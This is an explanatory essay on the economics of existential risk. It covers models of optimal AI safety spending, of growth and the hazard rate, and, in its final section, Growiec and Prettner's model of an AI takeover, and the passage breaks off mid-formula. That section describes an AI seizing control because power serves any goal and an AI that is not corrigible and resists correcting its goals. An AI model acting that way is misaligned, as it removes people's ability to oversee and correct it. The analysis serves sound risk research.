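Jones first tries deliberately low numbers. The risk is 1%, and a 1% rise in spending removes 0.01% of that risk, so e is 0.01. If a life is valued at $10 million and each American consumes about $56,000 a year, L is about 180. The rule then gives 0.01 × 1% × 180, or 1.8%.

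### The published results

Effectiveness and risk both change as spending rises, so a full solution needs a curve that links them. In Jones's baseline, there is a single 1% risk, ten years from now. Spending can remove at most half of this risk. Spending one year's GDP would halve the removable half, and each further year's GDP would halve it again. Risk aversion (γ) is 2, people discount the future at about 1% a year, and the model gives no weight to people not yet born.

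With these assumptions, Jones finds that the United States should spend 15.8% of GDP on safety every year for ten years, which would lower the risk to 0.67%. The other cases change one assumption at a time:

| Case | Spending each year, share of GDP | Risk that remains |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 15.8% | 0.67% |
| Initial risk of 0.5% | 8.3% | 0.39% |
| Initial risk of 2% | 23.2% | 1.20% |
| Only a fifth of the risk is removable | 5.9% | 0.93% |
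| A year's GDP removes 20% of the removable risk | 7.2% | 0.93% |
| A year's GDP removes 80% of the removable risk | 12.5% | 0.57% |
| The danger arrives after 20 years | 10.2% | 0.62% |
| Modest concern for future people | 29.5% | 0.56% |

Spending is lower than the baseline when money is less effective at reducing the risk, because people do better to consume it, and also when money is more effective, because they need to spend less. The last row adds a future population as large as today's, with each life worth twice the remaining life of a 40-year-old. That triples the stakes, but they are still tiny compared with the stakes under the total view of population ethics.

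Jones then ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2%, the share of that risk that could be removed from 0 to 100%, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1% of GDP a year. It was at least 1% of GDP in 65% of the runs and zero in 33%.

Spending nothing is best when even the first dollar buys less than a dollar's worth of safety. Jones tests for this by multiplying three numbers: the share of the removable risk that a year's GDP would remove (0.5), the number of years the spending lasts (10), and the value of removing all of the removable risk, in years of GDP (0.6). The product is 3, so some spending is justified. If it were below 1, people should spend nothing. Cutting any one of the initial risk, the removable share or the effectiveness of money to a fifth of its baseline value would lower the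 product to 0.6.

### Ten years of spending against one year of cost

The published percentages are higher than Jones's assumptions imply. If a life is worth $10 million, removing the whole 1% risk is worth $100,000 a person, or about 12% of GDP a year for ten years. Yet the baseline result is to spend 15.8% a year, or about $134,000 a person in total, to remove only a third of the risk, a reduction worth about $33,000 a person.

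The discrepancy arises because the model calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but compares the benefit with only one year of lost consumption. The number of years should have cancelled out of the test for zero spending, because spending for ten years instead of one multiplies both the cost and the benefit by ten. Without that factor of ten, the product is 0.3 instead of 3.

When the cost is counted in full, the best amount to spend in the baseline is zero. Jones's slides from August 2025 describe the baseline as spending a year's GDP to cut the risk from 1% to 0.75%. That would cost each American about $85,000 for a benefit worth $25,000. Even the first dollar buys only about 40 cents' worth of safety. Counting the full cost would also raise the share of simulations with zero spending from a third to more than four-fifths.

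The low case still supports spending, but a smaller amount. The 1.8% is a share of one year's consumption, or about $1,000 a person in total. Spread over ten years, that is about $35 billion a year for the United States.

Spending on safety could still be worthwhile. If spending a tenth of a year's GDP could halve the removable risk, the optimal amount in the corrected model would be about 2% of GDP a year for a decade. The optimal amount depends almost entirely on how much risk a dollar removes, and Jones had no data to estimate that.

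### How much risk does a dollar remove?

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, are far more optimistic about this number. They consider a ten-year programme against nuclear war, engineered pandemics and AI disasters that would cost the US government less than $400 billion. They judge it would lower the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by at least 0.1 percentage points, from about 1.85% a decade.

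The rest of the calculation is ordinary cost-benefit analysis. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five in nine people, so the programme would save an average of 181,500 American lives. Valuing each life at $7 million, the bottom of the US Department of Transportation's range, puts the benefit at $1.27 trillion. Discounting at 7% a year for ten years reduces this to $646 billion, which still exceeds the cost. About 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

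Shulman and Thornley think 0.5 percentage points is a better estimate of the fall in risk. Using that estimate, a value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the benefits are more than 20 times the cost.

Expressed per $100 billion, the assumptions about effectiveness are very far apart:

| Assumption | Fall in risk per $100 billion |
|---|---|
| Jones's baseline, for the first $100 billion | 0.001 points |
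| Needed to break even, at $10 million per American life | 0.003 points |
| Shulman and Thornley's cautious figure | 0.025 points |
| Shulman and Thornley's preferred figure | 0.125 points |

The dangers aren't quite the same, since Jones considers only extinction caused by AI. But the gap between the estimates is large enough to decide whether the spending is worthwhile, and neither figure comes from measurement. To defend the 0.1 points, Shulman and Thornley ask readers to imagine a huge set of worlds that fit what we know about ours. They claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe in at least one in 1,000 of them, and call this a low bar. That may be right, but it restates the estimate and gives no independent reason to accept it.

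The evidence is better for the part of the programme that deals with pandemics. Covid cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion, and pandemics that bad have occurred about once a century. Lowering the yearly chance of one from 1% to 0.8% would be worth $32 billion a year, more than the pandemic measures cost. There is no similar record of AI catastrophes, and AI safety accounts for at most $10 billion of the programme. On Shulman and Thornley's cautious values, that $10 billion would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 65,000.

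Estimates for safety research inside an AI company can be more optimistic still. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that divides its computing power between research on stronger models, safety research and serving customers. If customers give up AI services worth about two months' normal use and the company uses the freed computing power for safety, the chance of losing control of AI falls from 75% to 51%, or from 25% to 14% if the initial danger is smaller. In Jones's baseline, spending a full year's GDP lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point.

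Gan set the productivity of safety research to match a forecasting group's opinion that strict safety rules would cut the risk from 75% to 40%, treating those rules as equivalent to a 12-month pause. Gan warns that this match doesn't validate the model.

Some studies don't consider how effectively spending reduces the risk. In *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025), Growiec and Prettner find that even with risk estimates as low as those of the most optimistic AI experts, a planner would give up at least 10% of consumption every year to avoid an existential catastrophe. They conclude that underinvestment in safety is "colossal". But a high willingness to pay for complete safety supports that conclusion only if more spending would reduce the risk enough to justify its cost.

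### What people spend now

The *AI safety funder bulletin*, a mid-2026 digest of grantmakers, lists donations of roughly $0.55 billion for AI safety in 2025 and expected donations of about $1.8 billion in 2026. More than half of the 2026 figure comes from one funder, Coefficient Giving. The numbers are rough and include some double counting. They leave out funding from AI companies and from governments, whose funding overtook philanthropy around 2023, according to *A genealogy of AI safety*.

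The companies' share is hard to measure. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that about 6% of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research in a sample week in July 2026 went to safety. The company called this figure conservative because it counted work as capability work if it helped safety and capability equally. Gan notes that Anthropic spent $5.56 billion on computing in the second quarter of 2026, and that at least 73% of its computing spending in the first half of the year went to something other than serving paying customers. If all of that 73% went to research, a 6% safety share would be worth roughly $1 billion a year.

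Even if governments and other companies bring the total to $10 billion, that is about 0.03% of US GDP. Jones told Gilson (2026) that the right amount is "way bigger than anything we're spending now", and the August slides describe $100 billion a year as straightforward to justify. Based on the break-even figure in the table, $100 billion is justified if money is about three times as effective as in Jones's baseline.

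Shulman and Thornley's case for spending more on AI risk alone is weaker than when they made it. They estimated that less than $100 million a year was spent on reducing catastrophic risks from AI, and their programme would have raised that to at most $1 billion. Philanthropists expected to spend more than $1 billion in 2026. Shulman and Thornley's argument could still justify spending more, but it would need a new estimate of what the next $1 billion would achieve.

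### Could anyone spend $100 billion well?

The Counterfactual, a blog on AI policy, argues that safety research can't absorb even the billions that donors may soon offer. Only a few thousand people work on risks from AI. If there were 5,000, spending $100 billion a year would mean $20 million for each of them. Only 30 to 60 people in the field decide on grants. Three of them, at Coefficient Giving, handed out $140 million in a year. At that pace, giving away $100 billion a year would take more than 2,000 grantmakers.

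The blog proposes spending the money on advertising, films and lobbying for AI laws, where billions can be spent immediately. These might do more good than another research grant, but their effect on extinction risk is even harder to estimate.

Safety efforts could spend more on computing power than on salaries. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* notes that some safety research and better monitoring of AI systems in use need large amounts of it. In mid-2026, Anthropic alone was spending on computing at a rate of about $22 billion a year. But safety doesn't increase in proportion to the computing power used for it. Gan assumes that doubling the share used for safety from 5% to 10% speeds up learning about safety by only a fifth.

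One safety measure can also make another less valuable. In one of Shulman and Thornley's examples, an engineered disease has a 10% chance of escaping and, if it does, a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe, for a total risk of 1%. Halving the chance of escape lowers the total risk by half a percentage point. Halving the chance that an escape causes catastrophe as well lowers it by only another quarter of a point, although it may cost just as much.

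The objection about absorption is weaker if society tries to lower the risk by slowing AI development. Most of what the United States "spent" on Covid was lost output, so no agency had to find projects for it. Delaying a dangerous AI system likewise means forgoing its benefits in the meantime, but it requires few extra researchers. Whether the delay lowers the risk depends on what people do with the time.

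### Who should pay?

An AI company that spends more on safety bears the whole cost, while everyone shares the benefit. Jones compares this to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each company races because the others will race anyway, although all would be better off if everyone slowed down. Gilson reports that Jones suggests a tax on GPUs, the chips that run AI, to pay for safety research. The tax would also make the race more expensive.

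The AI Futures Project suggests the government could instead require companies to devote a minimum share of their computing power to safety. Gan's model compares two sources for that computing power. Taking it from customers means people get less use out of AI now. Taking it from research on stronger models delays those models, which gives safety researchers more time but also postpones the benefits.

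In Gan's baseline, taking computing power for safety from customers costs a company less than taking it from research, provided the company can use its research computers to serve customers once development ends. Taking it from research costs less if research uses more than 64% of the company's computing power. Anthropic's accounts suggest that its research exceeds that share, although their figure of at least 73% also includes free users and internal work. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six AI and chip companies signed in September 2026, requires monitoring and audits but does not set an amount of computing power for safety.

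### American prices for a worldwide risk

Jones uses American incomes and an American value of life, although extinction would kill more than 20 people elsewhere for every American. If people everywhere valued their lives at 180 times their yearly consumption, Jones's rule would have every country spend the same share of its consumption on lowering the risk. But with γ = 2, the utility function implies that poorer people would give up a smaller share, and the poorest nothing. Studies in which the value of a life rises more slowly than income imply instead that poorer people would give up a larger share.

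Valuing every life at $10 million treats people equally but produces a sum that nobody could pay. Removing a 1% risk of death for 8 billion people would be worth $800 trillion, or six to seven years of world output.

Shulman and Thornley avoid the problem by counting only American lives, which suits a government that answers to American voters but leaves out most of the people its spending would protect. They value a 0.1 percentage point reduction in risk at $646 billion for the United States, so a measure that achieved it for $1 trillion would fail their test. It could pass easily if several countries split the cost, though each country would still be better off if the others paid. The US government could also give some weight to foreigners' lives, as the Biden administration did when it included harm to other countries in its estimate of the cost of carbon emissions.

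## When growth itself changes the risk over time

In Jones's spending model, the danger is a 1% risk ten years away, however fast the economy grows. But people create many dangers by producing and inventing things, so growth can raise the hazard rate (δ). Growth can also pay for protection. In models that include both effects, faster growth is sometimes safer, because a slow economy may stay dangerous for longer.

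### Collapse and Russian roulette

Early models of this kind came from environmental economics. Cropper's *Regulating Activities with Catastrophic Environmental Effects* (1976) defines a catastrophe as an unforeseen event that reduces society's consumption to zero. Consumption can recover after radioactive pollution from a nuclear plant. If society unexpectedly uses up a resource that nothing can replace, the loss is permanent and the planner's sum of utility ends at that date. Clarke and Reed's *Consumption/pollution tradeoffs in an environment vulnerable to pollution-related catastrophic collapse* (1994) studies an irreversible collapse whose risk rises or stays the same as pollution builds up. In these models the planner partly controls the hazard by choosing how much to pollute, whereas the Stern Review took the hazard as given.

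In *Life and Growth* (2016), Jones applied the idea to research. In its "Russian roulette" model, every new technology makes people richer but carries a small chance of killing everyone. The rule is to stop research when v, the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, reaches the growth rate divided by the hazard. Jones's later model of how long to run a dangerous AI has the same rule.

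Suppose each doubling of consumption carries a 1% risk of extinction. A doubling adds 0.69 to the logarithm of consumption, so society should stop when v is about 69. If risk aversion (γ) is 2, society reaches that point at ten times today's consumption, after a total risk of about 3%. If γ is 1, society would continue for about 91 doublings and accept a total risk of 60%.

In a more detailed version of the model, people can also buy goods that save lives. Aschenbrenner (2019) explains in *Existential Risk and Growth* that society may then move workers and researchers into safety work and let consumption grow more slowly than it could, because years of life become more valuable relative to consumption as people get richer.

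In the Russian roulette model, the danger ends when research does, so stopping is safe, as it is in Jones's models of the choice about AI. Nuclear weapons don't fit this model because they would remain dangerous even if all research stopped.

### The hazard at each level, times the time spent there

The philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguishes state risk from transition risk. State risk comes from being at a given level of technology, and it adds up as long as people stay there. Transition risk comes from moving to a new level.

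Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, begin with state risk alone. Let A be the level of technology and δ(A) the hazard at that level. The chance that humanity never suffers the catastrophe is e^(−X), where X is the cumulative risk, the sum of the hazard over all future years:

X = ∫ δ(A(t)) dt.

If technology never stops advancing, it passes through each level exactly once. The same sum can therefore run over levels of technology instead of years:

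X = ∫ δ(A) × (dt/dA) dA.

The term dt/dA is the time the economy spends at each level of A. Faster growth shortens that time and leaves δ(A) unchanged, so it lowers X.

For example, suppose a dangerous period of technological development carries a hazard of 0.5% a year and ends when technology is about 2.7 times as advanced as at the start. At 1% growth, the period lasts 100 years, X is 0.5, and the chance of surviving is e^(−0.5), or 61%. At 2% growth, it lasts 50 years, X is 0.25, and the chance is 78%.

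Faster growth can still look reckless to the people living through it. Suppose humanity would reach the dangerous stretch in 40 years at 1% growth or in 20 years at 2%. At the slower rate, someone with 40 years left to live would never see it. At the faster rate, they would face 20 years of it and a 9.5% chance of dying in the catastrophe. In slides from January 2025, Trammell and Aschenbrenner point out that concern for the short term can be a reason to slow technology down, whereas caution is usually associated with concern for distant generations.

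The result also requires the economy's gains to last. If a boom raises technology to a more dangerous level and then collapses, the economy spends more time at that level without reaching safety any sooner.

Permanent stagnation is the worst case in this model because the hazard stays at its current level, X grows for ever, and the chance of long-run survival is zero. Going backwards would not help either. If a shock returned the world to 1924, the hazard might be lower for a while, but people would have to live through the invention of nuclear weapons and the Cold War standoffs again.

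### A hazard that never falls

Surviving for ever is possible only if X is finite, which requires the hazard to fall towards zero fast enough. Otherwise, catastrophe is certain eventually, and the chance of surviving for ever is zero with or without a temporary acceleration.

But it can greatly affect how long humanity lasts. A society that stays at a hazard of 0.1% a year survives for 1,000 years on average. If growth quickly raises the hazard to 1% a year and it stays there, the average falls to about 100 years. Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that acceleration can shorten civilisation's life expectancy. Someone who doubts that the hazard will ever fall therefore has a good reason to prefer slower growth, even though both paths end in catastrophe.

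### How wealth could make the hazard fall

So far, nothing in the model explains why advanced technology should become safe. Aschenbrenner's 2019 draft, written at Columbia University, offered an explanation. In it, the hazard rises with the economy's total consumption and falls with its total spending on safety. If 1% more consumption raises the hazard by 1.5% and 1% more spending on safety lowers it by 1%, doubling both raises the hazard by 41%. An economy that always devoted the same share of its resources to safety would then become steadily more dangerous as it grew.

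A richer society, however, has a reason to spend a larger share of its resources on safety. In the draft paper *Existential risk and growth*, Aschenbrenner (2020) concluded that the hazard may follow an inverted U, and that faster growth would raise it at first but improve the chance of long-run survival. Economists call this pattern a Kuznets curve, after Simon Kuznets, who suggested that inequality rises and then falls as countries develop. Nancy Stokey built a model in 1998 in which pollution also rises and then falls. In Aschenbrenner's model, however, nothing can prevent an eventual catastrophe if the hazard rises steeply enough with the size of the economy and new ideas become hard to find.

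The 2024 version replaces most of this machinery with one choice. Technology now grows at a fixed rate, and A is the most that people could consume. Each year a planner decides what fraction x of that amount they do consume, so C = Ax. The rest pays for safety, or is output that people forgo because the planner has banned a dangerous product. The hazard is

δ = δ̄ × A^α × x^β,

where δ̄ is a constant, α measures how much more dangerous technology makes the world, and β measures how strongly the hazard responds to restraint.

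With α = 1 and β = 2, doubling technology doubles the hazard if people consume everything they can. If they keep consumption at its old level instead, x halves, and the hazard is multiplied by 2 × 1/4, so it falls by half. Whenever β is larger than α, holding consumption constant lowers the hazard as technology grows. If β were smaller than α, people would have to keep reducing consumption to stop the hazard from rising.

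The planner compares the cost of a small sacrifice with its benefit. Giving up 1% of consumption costs welfare in proportion to C × C^(−γ), or C^(1−γ). It also lowers the hazard by β%, which is worth βδF, where F is the value of the future. While people are poor, the cost is larger and the planner makes no sacrifice, so the hazard rises with technology. Once the two are equal, the planner keeps them equal, which gives

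δ = C^(1−γ)/(βF).

With γ = 2, doubling consumption halves the hazard the planner will tolerate, and a more valuable future (a higher F) lowers it further. This happens at any positive rate of time preference (ρ), so it does not require unusual concern for future generations. The planner also becomes more careful as soon as faster growth is expected, because F rises before anyone is richer.

### A peak around 2049

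Trammell and Aschenbrenner illustrate the curve with a simulation that starts in 1949, when a nuclear war between superpowers first became possible. They set growth and ρ at 2%, γ at 1.5, α at 1 and β at 2, and choose δ̄ so that the hazard is about 0.1% a year in 2024, the figure from the Stern Review. The hazard peaks around 2049, at a little under 0.2%, and humanity's chance of surviving indefinitely from 2024 is about 65%.

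The hazard falls slowly after its peak. In the long run, consumption grows by 0.8% a year instead of 2%, and the hazard falls by 0.4% a year, so it takes about 170 years to halve. Roughly nine tenths of the cumulative risk after 2024 comes after the peak.

Acceleration raises the chance of survival slightly. If technology jumped ten years ahead in 2024, humanity would skip ten years at an annual hazard just above 0.1%, and its chance of survival would rise by 0.7 percentage points. If the invention that caused the jump carried a one-off risk (p) above 1.1%, that risk would outweigh this gain. At the AI researchers' median estimate of 5%, the chance of survival would fall from 65% to about 62%.

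The planner in the simulation spends nothing on safety until the hazard peaks, which is not how the world has behaved. The paper treats this as a defect and shows that a small change to the hazard function lets spending start earlier without affecting the long-run results.

A harder problem is that survival is possible only if γ is above 1. With γ = 1 and the other numbers unchanged, the hazard in year t approaches 1/t. This decline is too slow, because the chance of survival still halves every time the number of years doubles, and so approaches zero. The paper cites macroeconomic estimates that put γ above 1. But Viscusi and Aldy reviewed evidence on the value of a statistical life and found that people's willingness to pay for safety rises more slowly than their income. If that pattern held for extinction, richer societies would spend a smaller share of their income on preventing it, and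 the model's main mechanism would fail.

Greater patience would also reduce the hazard more than greater wealth would. In the long run of the simulation, doubling technology lowers the hazard at a given date by about 13%, while halving ρ lowers it by about 43%.

### Is the danger temporary?

The idea that humanity is passing through a short period of unusual danger is much older than these models. The astronomer Carl Sagan called this period the "time of perils", and Parfit and the philosopher Toby Ord have argued that it gives people alive today unusual responsibility for the future.

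The value of making this century safe depends heavily on whether the period of high risk ends. If the risk of extinction is 20% in every century, humanity will complete four more centuries on average, and eliminating this century's risk raises that to five. If the risk instead disappears after this century and humanity could last another 10,000 centuries, eliminating this century's risk adds an average of 2,000 centuries.

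The philosopher David Thorstad objects that those who rely on the second picture have mostly assumed it is true. According to an online *Summary* of his paper *High Risk, Low Reward*, he considers Aschenbrenner's Kuznets curve the best argument for a time of perils, but not a good enough one. In the model, the danger comes from consumption, but the most worrying risks plausibly come from the growth of technology, and a society that consumed less would not necessarily be safer from an engineered virus.

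Trammell and Aschenbrenner reply that Thorstad was criticising an earlier draft and that their current model is robust to the objection. The hazard in the current model depends on technology, and it rises as technology advances if people keep consuming the same share of what technology makes possible. But the planner can still lower it as far as necessary by reducing that share, because the model assumes that β is larger than α. Thorstad's doubt therefore now applies to that assumption, and nobody has the data to estimate either number.

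Alex Holness-Tofts makes a related criticism in *Existential Risk and Growth Deep Dive 3*, part of a series of online posts written with Ben Snodin about the 2020 version. Holness-Tofts points out that some technologies may be dangerous as soon as somebody discovers them, without mass production. The post also gives the counterargument that knowledge alone kills nobody, since a civilisation could know how to build nuclear weapons and never build one. This is fairly convincing for nuclear weapons, which need uranium and large factories, but much less so for anything a small group could make from published instructions, because restraint by nearly everyone might not be enough.

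### Dangers that come from the act of invention

Transition risk can remove the advantage of speed. Suppose five future experiments each carry a 5% chance of extinction. The chance of surviving all five is 77%, whether they take ten years or a hundred. Stopping for good after two would raise it to 90%, but merely delaying the other three would leave it at 77%.

In this example, the risk of each experiment doesn't depend on how many others are under way. To relax that assumption, Trammell and Aschenbrenner make the yearly hazard proportional to the speed of progress raised to the power ζ. Doubling the speed then multiplies the yearly hazard by 2^ζ but halves the time, so the cumulative transition risk is multiplied by 2^(ζ−1). With ζ = 1, as in Jones's models, speed doesn't change the cumulative risk. With ζ = 2, doubling the speed doubles it, as might happen if people need time to learn from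 one experiment before they start the next.

In the latest version, *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) deal with both kinds of risk together. They criticise earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and conclude that the growth rate with the lowest risk is typically positive and "may easily be high". Below that rate, faster growth increases both consumption and safety.

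The dangerous stretch from the earlier example shows how such a rate arises. The state hazard is still 0.5% a year, but there is now also a transition hazard, which rises with the square of the growth rate and equals 0.5% a year when growth is 2%.

| Growth | Years in the stretch | Cumulative state risk | Cumulative transition risk | Chance of surviving |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 100 | 0.5 | 0.125 | 54% |
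| 2% | 50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 61% |
| 4% | 25 | 0.125 | 0.5 | 54% |
| 10% | 10 | 0.05 | 1.25 | 27% |

The safest growth rate is 2%. If the state hazard were 0.05% a year, the safest rate would be about 0.6%, and at 0.005% it would be 0.2%. The safest rate is above zero whenever there is any state risk, but it can easily be lower than the world's current growth rate. 2PM's *Strategy* (2026), a business blog's commentary, misses this point. It quotes the paper's statement that the safest rate can be finite, then tells executives to outrun risk rather than wait it out.

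For AI, the practical issue is how much of the present danger comes from technology that already exists. Halting research would avoid the danger from AI systems that nobody has built yet, but it would not remove the danger from nuclear arsenals and known methods of making pathogens. If most of the danger comes from the unbuilt AI systems, the 10% row is a better guide to a rapid boom than the 2% row.

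In the 2024 model, if a good planner sets policy and safety spending has begun, a brief acceleration lowers risk as long as ζ is below 1 + β/(γ − 1), which is 5 with the simulation's values. This permissive limit depends on the assumption that one safety measure can protect against many experiments at once. Testing waste water for new diseases works this way, since it costs the same whether two laboratories are working or twenty, but every laboratory needs its own protective equipment. The authors acknowledge that their formula overstates the advantage of shared measures.

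### Safety work that keeps its own pace

The arguments for acceleration depend on protection speeding up along with danger. Trammell and Aschenbrenner give a counterexample in which the hazard is A × x, but x now falls on a fixed schedule, as 1/(1 + t)², however fast technology grows. The decline in x might represent treaties, institutions or habits of caution that take time to develop.

If the hazard starts at 1% a year and technology grows with the square root of 1 + t, the cumulative risk over all time is only 0.02, and humanity has a 98% chance of surviving for ever. If technology accelerates instead, growing with (1 + t)^1.5 from the same starting hazard, the hazard still falls, but the chance of surviving 10,000 years is only 14% and the chance of surviving for ever is zero.

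Holness-Tofts notes that the popular argument for slowing AI, that it gives safety researchers more time, depends on growth speeding up work on AI's abilities more than work on safety. Some evidence against this assumption is that much of the money for AI safety comes from rich donors. But Holness-Tofts also gives a reason to accept it: many people can work on AI's abilities at once, while safety research may be harder to divide up. Researchers may also be able to develop some safety methods only after the dangerous system exists, in which case a pause before then would achieve little.

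*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) models a case in which delay does help. An AI company faces a 75% chance of losing control of AI, an estimate from the AI Futures Project, if it develops systems at full speed for 18 months. Slowing down alone does not reduce the transition risk, and it adds months of state risk. But the company could first devote all its computing power to safety, then follow its original development path. What it learned would make every later system less dangerous.

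Growth in computing power makes this easier than it sounds. In Gan's scenario, a company's computing power doubles every six months, so one that starts a year late can repeat the original research with an eighth of its computing power instead of half. It can use some of the remainder for more safety work. Under one such plan, the chance of catastrophe falls to 8% and customers lose 13% of the value of five years of AI services. These numbers hold only if safety research is productive enough, and Gan stresses that nobody has measured how much a month of research reduces the hazard.

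Gan's plan is compatible with the case for faster general progress because it changes the order of research as well as its speed. Trammell and Aschenbrenner likewise say that supporting vaccines while discouraging tools for engineering pathogens may reduce risk more than speeding up or slowing down all research. Their theorem assumes that every technology moves forward together, and no AI policy has that effect.

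### When nobody acts like the planner

*Securing posterity*, Aschenbrenner's essay for general readers in Works in Progress, argues that "it is stagnation that is risky and it is growth that leads to safety". This is true in the model because the planner restricts dangerous technology more severely as society grows richer. A society that grew richer but refused to regulate would still face the danger and would lack this protection. Trammell and Aschenbrenner state that their results are not an argument against regulating risky technologies.

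*The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) draws a more cautious lesson from the models of Jones and Aschenbrenner. If societies should give safety increasing priority over growth as they get richer, safety may already deserve more weight than faster growth.

Real governments also differ from the planner. Each country has a reason to leave the cost of protection to others, which Holness-Tofts lists among the most important omissions from the 2020 model. As a rough illustration, the formula implies that in the long run of the simulation, a government that counted only a tenth of the future's value would tolerate about six times the hazard that the planner would.

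If such neglect stayed constant, the main result would still hold. The hazard would peak later and higher but would still fall as people got richer, and faster growth would still shorten the dangerous period. Competition could do more damage. A single planner for the whole world would have no reason to build nuclear weapons, because it would have no rivals. Rival countries do build them, and greater wealth lets them build more. Growth may likewise fund a race to develop AI before there is enough money for safety.

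The model also assumes that people keep control of x for centuries while the hazard slowly declines. An AI takeover would end that control, even if everyone survived and the economy kept growing.

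## Modelling an AI takeover in which production continues

In the April 2026 version of *The Economics of p(doom)*, Growiec and Prettner model futures in which AI takes over and machines keep producing. They ask how much extinction risk a planner should accept for the growth that could follow a takeover, and how much consumption people should give up to remove the risk.

### An economy that grows without people

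Production in this model takes physical action and instructions. Machines carry out nearly all the action, while people and software supply the instructions. At present, software still depends on people for some of the thinking. Transformative AI, meaning AI that can do every economically valuable task better than people, would end that dependence. Output would then be

Y = F(αK, A(hN + ψχK)).

Here K is the stock of machines, including computers and robots, and αK is the physical work they do. The other input is thinking. People contribute hN, the average person's skill times the population, and computers contribute ψχK, the efficiency of their algorithms times their computing power. Better technology (a higher A) makes both kinds of thinking more productive.

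An economy can keep adding computers per person, while the number of brains per person stays fixed. As K grows, hN therefore becomes negligible, and the two inputs and output all grow in line with K. Suppose that $1 of machines produces 50 cents of output a year, 70% of output goes into new machines, and 5% of machines wear out each year. The economy then grows by 30% a year without any contribution from people.

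Machines raise output much less while human thought remains essential. If machines and human thought start with equal weight and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5, doubling the machines raises output by a third, and no number of machines can more than double it. Lasting growth must then come from technology that makes people's thinking more productive. Growiec and Prettner assume growth of 1.75% a year in this case. For the machine economy, they try rates from 5% to 40% and consider 20% to 30% plausible because computing power has historically grown that fast.

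### Does explosive growth require a takeover?

Growiec and Prettner think AI would take over decision-making. Production depends on decisions by managers, politicians and generals, and if people kept making them, the rest of the economy would have to wait. Companies would also hand decisions to AI to keep up with competitors that had already done so. An AI might also seize control, because power and resources help with almost any goal.

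This is a good argument that people would delegate most decisions, but a weaker one that they would lose the ability to overrule them. The members of a pension fund, for example, leave thousands of decisions to managers whom they can still dismiss. Human decisions hold back growth only if the economy needs more of them as it gets bigger. If people set the goals and rarely intervened, machines could work at full speed between interventions. The harder problem is whether people would understand a machine-run economy well enough to know when to intervene.

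In later work too, fast growth and an AI takeover need not happen together. Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026), in *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI*, describe a future in which growth speeds up while human-owned companies still collect the income from AI. AI systems gain control of that income only in a separate scenario. *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) likewise treats artificial labour as something that people can own and accumulate, as they do machines. Neither paper refutes the premise, because owning an AI doesn't guarantee being able to stop it.

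### Four steps to catastrophe

Growiec and Prettner break the risk into four steps. Transformative AI arrives within some period with probability p₁. If it arrives, it takes over with probability p₂. If it takes over, its goals conflict with human flourishing from the start with probability p₃. If its goals are good at first, there is still a probability p₄ that it is not corrigible, meaning that it won't correct its goals when circumstances change or people discover a mistake. The total probability of catastrophe is

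p₁p₂p₃ + p₁p₂(1 − p₃)p₄.

If every step has a probability of 0.5, the first term is 12.5% and the second is 6.25%, for a total of about 19%. There is a 50% chance that transformative AI never arrives and a 25% chance that it arrives but doesn't take over. That leaves only about 6% for a takeover that goes well and makes people immensely rich.

Growiec and Prettner chose the step values themselves to roughly match well-known people's overall estimates, and they warn readers not to attribute the steps to those people. The examples show how little the total reveals:

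| p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Chance of catastrophe | Chance of a takeover that goes well |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5 | 19% | 6% |
| 1, 0.3, 0.3, 0.5 | 20% | 11% |
| 1, 0.8, 0.1, 0.1 | 15% | 65% |

Dividing the risk into steps also shows where effort would do the most good. If every step has a probability of 0.5, halving the chance of a takeover halves the risk, to 9%. Halving the chance of bad initial goals lowers it only to 16%, because many AI systems that start with good goals still go wrong later.

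### What the AI maximises

In the good outcome, the AI chooses human consumption over time to maximise the same welfare sum as a human planner would. Growiec and Prettner describe five ways in which this could fail:

| Failure | What the AI maximises | Output | Human consumption | Human survival |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It doesn't care about people | Some other good, such as paperclips | Keeps growing | Zero | Extinction at takeover |
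| Its goal is too narrow | Only some of the goods people need | Keeps growing | Zero once the AI stops supplying an essential good | Extinction at takeover or later |
| Its goal is too wide | Goods people need plus one that kills them | Keeps growing | Zero once the lethal good spreads | Extinction at takeover or later |
| It ignores side effects | Human consumption, without allowing for the danger this creates | Grows while the AI keeps running the economy | Grows until people die out | Extinction is eventually certain, at an unknown date |
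| It stops working | Nothing, once it has stopped | Collapses | Collapses | Uncertain |

The paperclip case uses the same mathematics as the good outcome. The AI divides output between new machines and a good that it values, and the two cases differ only in what that good is. All else equal, total output follows the same path whether people are enjoying unlimited wealth or are all dead, although statisticians might not count the machines' output as GDP after extinction.

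When an AI's goal is too narrow, it supplies the goods its designers listed and cuts those they left out, such as fresh water or breathable air, because providing them uses resources without advancing its goal. The catastrophe may be delayed if the AI must first invent a way to provide the listed goods without the omitted ones. This failure requires an AI that counts goods as delivered whether or not anyone is there to use them, since an AI that valued goods only when living people consumed them would have a reason to keep people alive.

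A goal that is too wide might include a pleasurable new drug that turns out to be deadly, or bacteria that are useful for making fuel but kill people. The initial goal might have seemed reasonable because neither existed when the AI's designers chose that goal.

In Trammell and Aschenbrenner's model, safety spending lowers the hazard rate (δ). An AI that ignored side effects might never start that spending, even as its growth polluted the planet or made war more likely. A breakdown of the AI would also be dangerous, because people might not know how to run the factories it had designed and would have to rebuild with whatever skills they still had.

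### How much risk would a planner accept?

To weigh these dangers against growth, Growiec and Prettner use the utility function

u(C) = (C^(1−γ) − 1)/(1 − γ),

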